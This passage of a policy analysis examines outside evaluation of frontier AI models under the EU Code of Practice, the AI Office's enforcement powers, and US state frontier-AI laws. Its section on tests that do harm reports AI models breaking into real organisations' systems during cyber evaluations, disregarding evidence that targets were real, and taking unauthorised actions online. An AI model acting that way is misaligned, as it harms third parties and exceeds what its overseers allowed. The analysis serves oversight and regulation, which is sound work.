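| 1 (black-box) | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 (grey-box) | Also retrain the model on the evaluator's own data and see some internal calculations | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
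| 3 (white-box) | Also examine and change the model's internal states | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More innovative | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

A provider that used this scheme to justify level 1 for every model would find it hard to defend that choice, because the rest of Appendix 3 requires outside evaluations to meet the same standards as internal ones, including state-of-the-art elicitation. If testers need to retrain a model to bring out its abilities, evaluators who can only send it requests don't have adequate access.

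Deeper access creates risks for the company. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of the model's design, and one who tests models for several developers may pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks, for instance with a controlled interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

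### Access after release, and protection from retaliation

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 separately requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, that version's written reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must also publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, so a university group that suspects a weakness can apply without waiting for an invitation.

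The provider may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing their findings. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by up to 30 business days.

The delay can be longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The provider is the first to decide whether the exception applies, and the more serious a finding is, the easier the exception will be to claim. The protection appears to cover only evaluators whom the provider has admitted, so someone who finds a flaw through an ordinary account may not be protected.

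### When the provider finds no evaluator

A provider may go without outside tests if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint one. It must also promptly notify the evaluators it identifies and explain in the Model Report how it met these conditions.

The terms a provider offers evaluators matter as much as its search for them. If it offers five days of access and every evaluator declines, it has found qualified evaluators but offered them poor terms. The AI Office can check this by asking the provider for its call for evaluators, the date of the call and the replies.

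The provider must also treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the earlier example of a model that scores 38% against a cyber tier of 50%, adding a 10-point safety margin gives 48%, just below the tier. If outside testers had got the previous model to score six points higher than the provider had, the provider should add about six points for the missing outside tests. That brings the total to 54%, so it has to treat the tier as reached.

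### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

The other exemption is for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed, such as a cheaper version of an existing product. The provider applies it separately to each systemic risk, so a model can be exempt for biological weapons but not for cyber offence.

The provider first chooses a safe reference model. This model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment and have a Model Report at the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a provider knows enough about its own models, but assumes this for another company's model only if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's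 risks are unacceptable.

The rule for older models is generous, because they may never have been assessed under the Code. The rule matters less each year, since a new flagship model will rarely score as low as one from before July 2025.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After looking for risks, the provider foresees no materially different scenario for how the harm could happen.
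2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick but state-of-the-art benchmarks of both general ability and the ability relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The provider knows of no differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

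The provider must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. If both models score 60 and each score is accurate to within three points, the true difference could be about four points in either direction. The provider then needs either a larger test or a new model that scores clearly lower.

Small increases could add up if a provider compared each model with the one before it. Ten releases that each gained one point would produce a ten-point rise without any outside tests. The Code seems to prevent this by requiring newer reference models to have completed the full assessment, although a provider might argue that an assessment shortened by this exemption is still complete. The better reading is that a provider must always compare a new model with one that had a full assessment of its own.

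A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if researchers discover a danger in it. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or do all the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on sale during that time unless the provider finds its risks unacceptable under the ordinary rules.

### A successor with the same scores and new tools

Suppose a provider's current model has completed the full assessment. Its successor gets identical scores on every benchmark, including the hacking tasks. But the successor can also control a web browser, run programs on rented servers and keep working overnight, whereas users of the older model had to copy its instructions and carry them out themselves.

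The successor meets the benchmark condition, because the benchmarks give both models the same simple tools, but it probably fails the condition about scenarios. If an attack on one company succeeds 2% of the time with either model, a criminal who could attack five companies a week with the old model would succeed on average once every ten weeks. With the successor, the same criminal could attack 200 a week and succeed on average four times a week, so the harm would be 40 times greater at the same benchmark score.

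The provider would need outside tests for cyber offence, even though the third condition names capabilities, tendencies and safeguards but not tools, which the Code classes as "affordances". The condition also excludes a model from the exemption if there are other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen, and the Code lists access to tools as a source of systemic risk. The provider might still claim the exemption for harmful manipulation if it could show that the new tools make no material difference to that risk, but this seems doubtful for a model that can open accounts and post messages by itself.

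### The other duties that fall away

A provider that claims this status also avoids several duties besides outside testing:

| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | The model is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | The same condition |
| Routine update of the Model Report every six months | The model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the provider identified |
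| Public summary of the Model Report | The model is similarly safe or safer |
| Public summary of the Framework | All of the provider's models are similarly safe or safer |

The provider still has to send the AI Office a Model Report and justify the model's status in it. But if the claim is wrong, the exemption removes the outside tests that might disprove it and the public summary that might lead someone to question it. The AI Office should therefore read these justifications early, even though these models are supposed to be the safer ones.

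### What evaluators got in 2025 and 2026

Charnock and colleagues found from Anthropic's own reports that outside evaluators had about a week in 2025 to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of them, the research organisation Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of enough time, so a shorter period doesn't prove a breach. But a provider that allows one working week, a quarter of that time, should have to explain why it was enough.

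With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They have also mostly worked with black-box access and limited information. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but this assurance is less useful than seeing the results. Companies fairly object that long evaluations can delay a release. A company may also keep changing the model during a four-week evaluation, so the evaluators could test something quite different from the final product.

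METR had much deeper access when it studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it could examine data on training and computation, see results for unreleased models and interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The study shows how much access a willing company can provide, but it would not by itself satisfy Appendix 3.5 because it did not test a particular model's dangers before release.

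Anthropic also controlled which non-public information was published. It had the right to redact such information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. He added, "We redacted a lot", and argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

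That is a reasonable argument for keeping evidence from competitors, but a weak one for keeping it from a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality. Under the Code, evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The provider must include their available reports in its Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A provider could therefore restrict a report in advance through its contract with the evaluator. The AI Office could then ask for the unredacted version.

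### Who chooses the evaluator, and how many there are

The provider selects the evaluator and often pays it, so an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. It could stop testing a few days early or describe a worrying result in mild words, without falsifying anything. The provider must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report, but if three are qualified, it can still pick the one with the mildest reports.

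The Code's first draft named the AI Office among the bodies that could test models before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. That would have reduced the problem, but the final Code relies on evaluators whom the provider appoints. Government institutes outside the EU are another option. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British institutes with materially improving its security. These institutes don't depend on contracts from developers, though they still need developers' cooperation to get access to unreleased models. The AI Office could also compare evaluators across the Signatories' reports and identify any that never find a problem.

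Being strict about independence would be easier if there were more evaluators to choose from. Suppose ten providers each release four models a year, and each model needs a 20-day test for each of the four specified risks. That makes 160 tests a year. A team that works 220 days a year can do 11, so the providers would need about 15 fully booked teams. The exemption for similarly safe models would reduce that number, but each team also needs expertise in a particular risk, and a biologist can't fill a gap in a cybersecurity team. Providers also tend to release models at similar times, when every team is already busy.

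The shortage makes the failed-search exemption easier to claim honestly. It also means that a mistake by one evaluator can affect many tests.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack invented targets in a closed environment. But the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities.

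Anthropic's own accounts, beginning with Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), give the sequence:

- 23 July: Anthropic begins to review past tests because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and stops all cyber evaluations the same day.
- 24 July: it has identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs.
- 27 July: it notifies Irregular and starts contacting the three organisations.
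- 30 July: it publishes its findings.
- 31 August: it announces that external cyber evaluations have resumed.
- September: it discloses a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. The same partner had built all four tests, according to Anthropic, and four different models were involved.

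The halt on external cyber tests of unreleased models lasted "several weeks", according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, while internal tests resumed sooner. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It now asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the model from the internet by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor it throughout.

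These conditions are sensible, but small evaluators may struggle to meet them, which could worsen the shortage. They also go beyond Appendix 3.5, which requires evaluators to have information security protocols but doesn't mention protecting outsiders from the model. The appendix also has no exemption for when outside testing is unsafe. A provider that wanted to release a more capable model during such a halt would have to wait, or show that no available evaluator was qualified and allow for the added uncertainty.

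Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that their targets were real, and that it had relied too much on the models' statements about their own beliefs. METR is conducting a separate investigation, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

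The incidents aren't a good argument for keeping tests inside the company. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Government testers have had trouble too. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

However, the Code's protection of evaluators may prevent a provider from ever learning that its model has attacked someone. Anthropic found the incidents by searching stored records of its tests, but a provider can't store or analyse an independent evaluator's runs without the evaluator's permission. Full permission would let the provider see how the evaluator tests. Evaluators could instead permit an automatic monitor that stops a run and alerts both sides when the model leaves its permitted area, without showing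 the provider the rest of the test.

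## How the AI Office can review a provider's judgement

The AI Office doesn't have to accept what a provider, or an evaluator it chose, reports about a model. But the AI Act doesn't specify how wrong a provider's judgement has to be before the Office can overrule it. Lawyers call this the standard of review, and a strict standard would leave providers with much less discretion.

### From an alert to a fine

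Take again the invented provider whose model solved 38% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. It had set its cyber tier at 50%, so it added a safety margin of 5 points and released the model without extra safeguards. Some members of the scientific panel now suspect that the model is much better at hacking than the test showed. The Act provides for these steps, though the Commission can skip some of them:

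| Step | When it is available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | The Commission doesn't have to act on it |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | The office must first consult the member states' representatives |
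| Corrective measures (Article 93) | They are "necessary and appropriate" | New safeguards require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules or failed to cooperate, intentionally or negligently | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. The implementing regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2025), requires a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert. That means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, so the few members who know a lot about hacking would have to persuade many who don't. The Commission can also open a case without an alert, for example after a complaint. Mondaq notes that businesses building on a model have a statutory right to complain to the AI Office about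 its provider.

The office would probably start by asking for documents. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation the provider had to draw up and any additional information it needs to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). In this case, it could ask for the results of all 100 tasks, the testers' logs and the calculation behind the 5-point margin. The provider's lawyers can send the reply, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

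If the documents are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has one representative from each member state and cannot veto the evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. It can request access through an API, which lets other software connect to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

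Article 92's wording is broad enough to include a model's weights, though it doesn't mention them. A provider could object that handing over the weights is unnecessary if the office can test an unfiltered version of the model on the provider's own servers. These articles also don't expressly allow the office to enter a model provider's premises or interview its staff. According to Mondaq, the office does have those powers for the AI systems it supervises, so it could inspect a company's offices more easily when investigating its chatbot than when investigating the underlying model.

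Suppose the office's testers work on the model for another month and get it to solve 52% of the tasks. The Commission can then request measures under Article 93, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows an odd gap in the Commission's powers. Point (a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The Commission can request new safeguards against systemic risk only under point (b), which requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of such a risk. Point (c), on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, has no such condition. Read literally, Article 93 would let the Commission take a model off the market without evaluating it, but would require an evaluation before the Commission could request a better filter.

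A court would probably not accept that result, because the EU's principle of proportionality forbids a harsh measure where a milder one would work. The Commission should therefore normally also test a model before withdrawing it, unless the danger is too urgent to wait for testing.

The provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, such as giving the hacking features only to vetted users. The Commission can make these binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Closing the case this way saves both sides years of litigation, but nobody then decides whether the original 5-point margin was lawful, so other providers learn little from the case.

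Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that EU market surveillance law gives sellers of ordinary products. The Commission must state its grounds and hear the provider before it acts, normally allowing at least ten working days for a response. Before imposing a fine, it must also send the provider its preliminary findings.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while one with €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the same maximum for every infringement it lists. A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European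 Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### What the AI Office has to prove

A provider would argue that the AI Office must show the provider's judgement was unreasonable. Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" allow more than one right answer, and a provider that chose a defensible answer has complied even if the office prefers another. Fines also require intent or negligence, and it would be unfair to call a provider negligent for failing to guess a number the regulator had never published.

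The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which is more than making a reasonable attempt. Articles 91 to 93 do not oblige the office to defer to a provider. The office's power to test models would also have little point if it could not act on a serious danger because the provider's mistake was understandable.

The text supports both arguments, but they apply to different powers. A fine for breaching Article 55 depends on the provider's conduct, so the Commission should have to show that a competent provider could not have defended the decision. An order to add safeguards depends on the risk, so once an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, the office can rely on its own judgement, even if the provider acted reasonably on what it knew at the time.

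In the invented case, the office could justify both demanding a filter and imposing a fine. It doesn't need to know the correct margin to see that 5 points was too small, because chance alone could move the result of a 100-task test by about 10 points. Suppose instead that the provider had used 1,000 tasks and a 10-point margin, and had explained both choices well. The office could still demand a filter after its own testers reached 52%, but it would struggle to justify a fine merely because it would have chosen a 15-point margin.

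Proportionality also leaves the provider some choice in how to reduce a risk, even after the office has overruled the provider's assessment of it. If the office wants a filter but the provider can show that account monitoring would reduce the risk just as much at a lower cost, the office should accept the monitoring.

There is no judgment yet on how closely the AI Office should review a provider's decision. EU courts have dealt with a related question, which is how closely judges should review the Commission when it makes a complex technical assessment. They generally don't redo the assessment, but they check how the Commission reached it:

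- In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Commission had refused a university a customs exemption for an electron microscope. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid, partly because the experts advising the Commission lacked knowledge of the relevant sciences and the university had had no chance to put its case.
- In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although the science was uncertain. It also held that a preventive measure can't be based on a purely hypothetical risk.
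- In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required judges to check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion.

These cases help the AI Office more than they help providers. The office wouldn't have to prove that a model will cause a disaster, but it would need evidence, such as test results, and staff who understand it. A provider can't simply claim from the office the latitude that judges give the Commission, because judges defer to the Commission as the body the law has put in charge. The provider can still use the *Tetra Laval* questions to challenge the office's evidence. For example, if the office's testers had counted cheating as success, the provider could argue that the 52% figure doesn't support the office's conclusion.

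A provider is also unlikely to win by challenging the duties themselves. When Amazon challenged its duties under the Digital Services Act, the court accepted that they interfered with the company's freedom to conduct a business, but upheld them because only "manifestly inappropriate" measures are unlawful (EU Law Analysis, 2026). That lenient test applies to the legislature's choices and doesn't determine how the Commission should treat a company's risk assessment.

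Some scholars doubt that either the company or the Commission should make some of these choices. I-CONnect's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* describes the two as joint "systemic risk managers" who have to interpret contested values, such as public security, with very little guidance from the legislature. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited EU institutions' power to delegate wide political discretion to other bodies. A judge who wanted to protect the AI Act from this objection would have reason to require strict review against objective criteria. Such a review would be harder for a judgement about harm to "society as a whole" than for the results of a hacking test.

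The Cambridge Commentary doesn't yet help much with these powers. It launched with only Chapter V, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Articles 90 to 94 are in Chapter IX, which its editors planned to add later. Even then, it may not settle the question, because it sets out the strongest arguments on each side.

Signing the Code changes what the office has to prove. A Signatory has written down its own tiers, margins and methods, so the office can often show that the Signatory broke its own rules without arguing about what those rules should have been. A Signatory that follows its Framework and the office's guidance has a good defence against a charge of negligence. If a company has not signed the Code, the office first has to decide what to compare the company's approach with.

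### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used these powers in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the information requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so 29 August must be wrong for at least some of them. 24 August is therefore better supported, though the Commission doesn't appear to have published the date.

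The requests covered two subjects. In those on safety, the AI Office asked how providers secure their models, what access they give external evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the office asked how companies had followed up on evaluators' safety recommendations. The question is useful because the Code doesn't generally require providers to follow evaluators' advice. A company that rejected a recommendation now has to explain why.

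The other requests concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, they went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking that a reply is optional. In EU competition law, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer. According to Mondaq, the same rules apply to requests about the AI systems that the office supervises. For models, Article 91 has no separate category of simple request. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

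It is less clear which companies received which questions. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, on subjects from security to training. Mondaq applies the figure only to the requests on copyright and training data. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, which suggests that only some of the companies had to answer them. That would also fit better with the drafters' assumption that there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

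Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies and had not named the companies, though Chinese firms were among them. Three days later Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents both companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. These reports are consistent with the Commission's statement that the office asked the two companies about models that breached containment.

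Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The companies could point to the exclusion for testing before release. The requests don't themselves establish a breach. As of early December 2026, no evaluation under Article 92, corrective measure or fine from these cases appears to have become public.

### How the Signatory Taskforce narrows choices

The office can also limit providers' discretion without opening a case, through the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. The Taskforce can't amend the Code or impose a penalty, but the office can use it to explain what it expects before a dispute begins.

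An explanation there can matter a lot later, because Signatories have agreed to follow the office's guidance when they interpret the Code. If the office tells them all that a five-task test is never enough to rule out a cyber risk, a company that relies on such a test can no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know, even though the Code's wording hasn't changed. This makes negligence easier to prove. The office's position that marginal-risk clauses are only for exceptional circumstances could have the same effect.

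But a remark in a meeting is a poor substitute for published guidance. Companies can remember it differently, and a court may not regard it as guidance. Providers that haven't signed the Code can't take part, although the office may later compare their methods with what Signatories do. Members also share an interest in undemanding interpretations, and the people who would bear the risk aren't present to object. Publishing each agreed interpretation with its reasons would solve most of these problems. The Commission did something similar in October when it published its report on how to allocate responsibility for risk inside a company.

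### Staff, access and pressure

Soares puts the AI Office's safety unit at 38 people, far fewer than the 100 that the Code's chairs wanted. The Associated Press reports 38 additional staff, but these may be the same people, since one report could be based on a misreading of the other. Even if all 38 were new recruits to the unit, it would have only 76 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

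For a rough estimate, suppose ten providers each submit four Model Reports a year, and three people need four weeks to review each one properly. That takes 480 person-weeks, or about 11 full-time staff. If the office also evaluates ten of the models for all four specified risks, with four people working for four weeks on each risk, it needs about 15 more. That leaves about 12 of the 38 people for Frameworks, incident reports, compliance dialogues, the Taskforce and any court cases.

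The unit could probably read what providers send, but it couldn't handle several contested cases at once. The skills of its staff may matter more than their number. If nobody in the unit can get a model to perform as well as the provider's testers can, the unit's evaluations will underestimate the danger. Those evaluations may also not withstand the kind of court review applied in *Technische Universität München*.

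The office can bring in outside help. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists advice on evaluation methods among the panel's tasks, and the Commission has issued a tender for technical assistance that includes testing the safety of AI agents. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays reporting by the German technology outlet Heise. The environments need to be secure so that the regulator's own tests don't let a model escape, which is the kind of incident it is investigating.

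Political pressure could also affect how the office uses its powers. Most of the leading providers are American, and President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. Help Net Security expected the new powers to further strain relations between the Commission and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission also handles the EU's trade negotiations, so the AI Office is more exposed to such threats than an independent agency would be.

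There is no public evidence that pressure from Washington has changed a decision about a model. The Commission also fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, as etailment reports. But such pressure would be hard to detect, because its most likely effect would be that the office never opened an investigation.

### Dialogue or early penalties

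The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and plans to use formal powers when they aren't sufficient. In these dialogues, the AI Office asks a provider about its methods and suggests improvements. This suits a small team that needs to learn how models work. A provider is also more likely to share an embarrassing test result in a conversation than in a proceeding that could end in a fine. And since nobody knows exactly what "appropriate" requires, it is often fairer to explain the requirement to a provider before punishing it for a breach.

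Campaigners for early penalties can answer that providers had a full year of dialogue before August 2026 and that their models still broke into other organisations' systems that summer. The public also cannot tell from private talks whether a company changed anything.

The size of the fines is another reason for the regulator to be firm. If a provider with €20 billion in turnover expects to earn an extra €200 million by skipping a month of tests, the maximum fine of €600 million will deter it only if it thinks the chance of getting that fine is above one in three. A regulator known for preferring conversation will struggle to convince providers that the chance is that high. The threat of losing access to the EU market is stronger, but a provider may doubt that the Commission would carry it out.

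The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph writes that platforms which might have treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously. This supports early formal action more than early fines. But the Commission had a larger and more experienced team for platforms than the AI Office has for models.

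The office could reasonably penalise a late incident report or a misleading reply without months of talks first, because neither involves a difficult technical judgement. A disputed safety margin is better suited to dialogue, at least the first time. If the provider defends the same weak margin for its next model after hearing the office's objection, the office would have a much stronger case that the provider was negligent.

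## How American state laws divide the same decisions

American state laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, largely leave decisions such as the size of a safety margin to the company, and penalise it if it doesn't do what it has published. A state attorney general would therefore rarely be able to challenge a company's safety margin as too small.

California adopted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July, according to *Illinois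 Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The three laws are very similar except for Illinois' audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). The New York State Senate's text repeats one of California's legislative findings almost word for word.

### Who is covered, and for which risks

California's statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained such a model would have to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety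 framework.

The European Commission can apply the EU's rules to a model below their computation threshold, but no California agency can do the same under the state's law. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore stays outside California's law, even if it is very capable, unless the legislature changes the definition. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should change it.

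Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds. New York's law exempts academic research and covers only models developed or operated in the state, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The legislatures also chose the risks themselves. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

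- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Illinois General Assembly's earlier version of SB 315 sets the same harm limits.

A developer has much less room to argue about this list than a provider has about the EU's general definition, but the list is narrower. It leaves out discrimination and election manipulation. It also seems to leave out a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model at every step, however large the damage, because a human is supervising the model. The EU's definition of cyber offence would include that attack.

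California is stricter than some companies' own policies on one point. A developer can disregard the risk from information only if the information is already publicly available in similar form from a textbook or another source that isn't a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. Because a competitor's chatbot doesn't count, the baseline for this kind of risk doesn't rise each time a company releases a model. Such a rise is the main danger with marginal-risk clauses.

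### Holding a company to its own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. The developer sets the thresholds itself. It must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before a release, but the statute doesn't require it to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

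With each new frontier model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in an ordinary system card.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company departs from its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that departs from its framework by honest mistake still breaks the law.

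The technique lets a state enforce safety commitments without deciding how safe a model should be. A lawyer with no technical training can compare a company's promise to test for four weeks with logs showing the tests lasted two. The technique also lets companies with different models use different methods.

### Why a vague promise is safer

A drawback of precise promises is that they are easier to break than vague ones. Suppose company A promises in its framework to test every new model for at least four weeks and to withhold any model that solves more than half of a fixed set of hacking tasks. Company B promises only "appropriate testing". When a rival announces a launch, A cuts its testing to three weeks and B cuts its testing to one. A has broken its framework and B probably hasn't, even though A tested for three times as long, so A's lawyers have a good reason to recommend B's wording.

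The low maximum penalty weakens this incentive. California's is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the amendments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If A had a 20% chance of breaking its promise in a given year, and the state had a 50% chance of proving it, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000. That gives a company with revenue above $500 million little reason to rewrite its framework, but also little financial reason to keep its promise. Bad publicity and the risk that someone will cite the broken promise in another lawsuit probably matter more.

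Defenders of the approach have three replies. The first is that a company can't leave out a difficult subject, because the Attorney General can also penalise it for failing to publish a compliant document. A framework that didn't mention internal use of models would breach the statute even if the company carefully followed the rest. But the company only has to describe its approach, so it could comply by fully describing a weak one.

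Publication also lets researchers, customers and journalists compare companies. If A replaced its four-week promise with "appropriate testing", it would have to publish the new framework and a justification, and readers could see that competitors still gave a number. The evidence so far is mixed, because some of the fuller frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index still lacked numerical thresholds.

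A vague framework doesn't protect a company that makes specific false claims elsewhere. If B falsely told customers that independent experts had tested its model for a month, the ban on misleading statements could apply even though B's framework never promised such testing.

These replies show that a company will find it hard to avoid a subject, but not that it will commit to a number. California could require at least one measurable threshold for each of the three risks, as the EU Code does for its four, and still let the company choose the level.

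The rule on changes also needs tightening. A developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it could apparently raise a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. A court might hold that the old framework binds the developer until it publishes the new one, but the statute doesn't make this clear. Requiring developers to publish changes before their next release would remove the doubt.

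### Reports, regulators and penalties

The states differ more in how quickly they want to hear about incidents and who acts on the reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Main agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
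| Who enforces | Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General | Attorney General |
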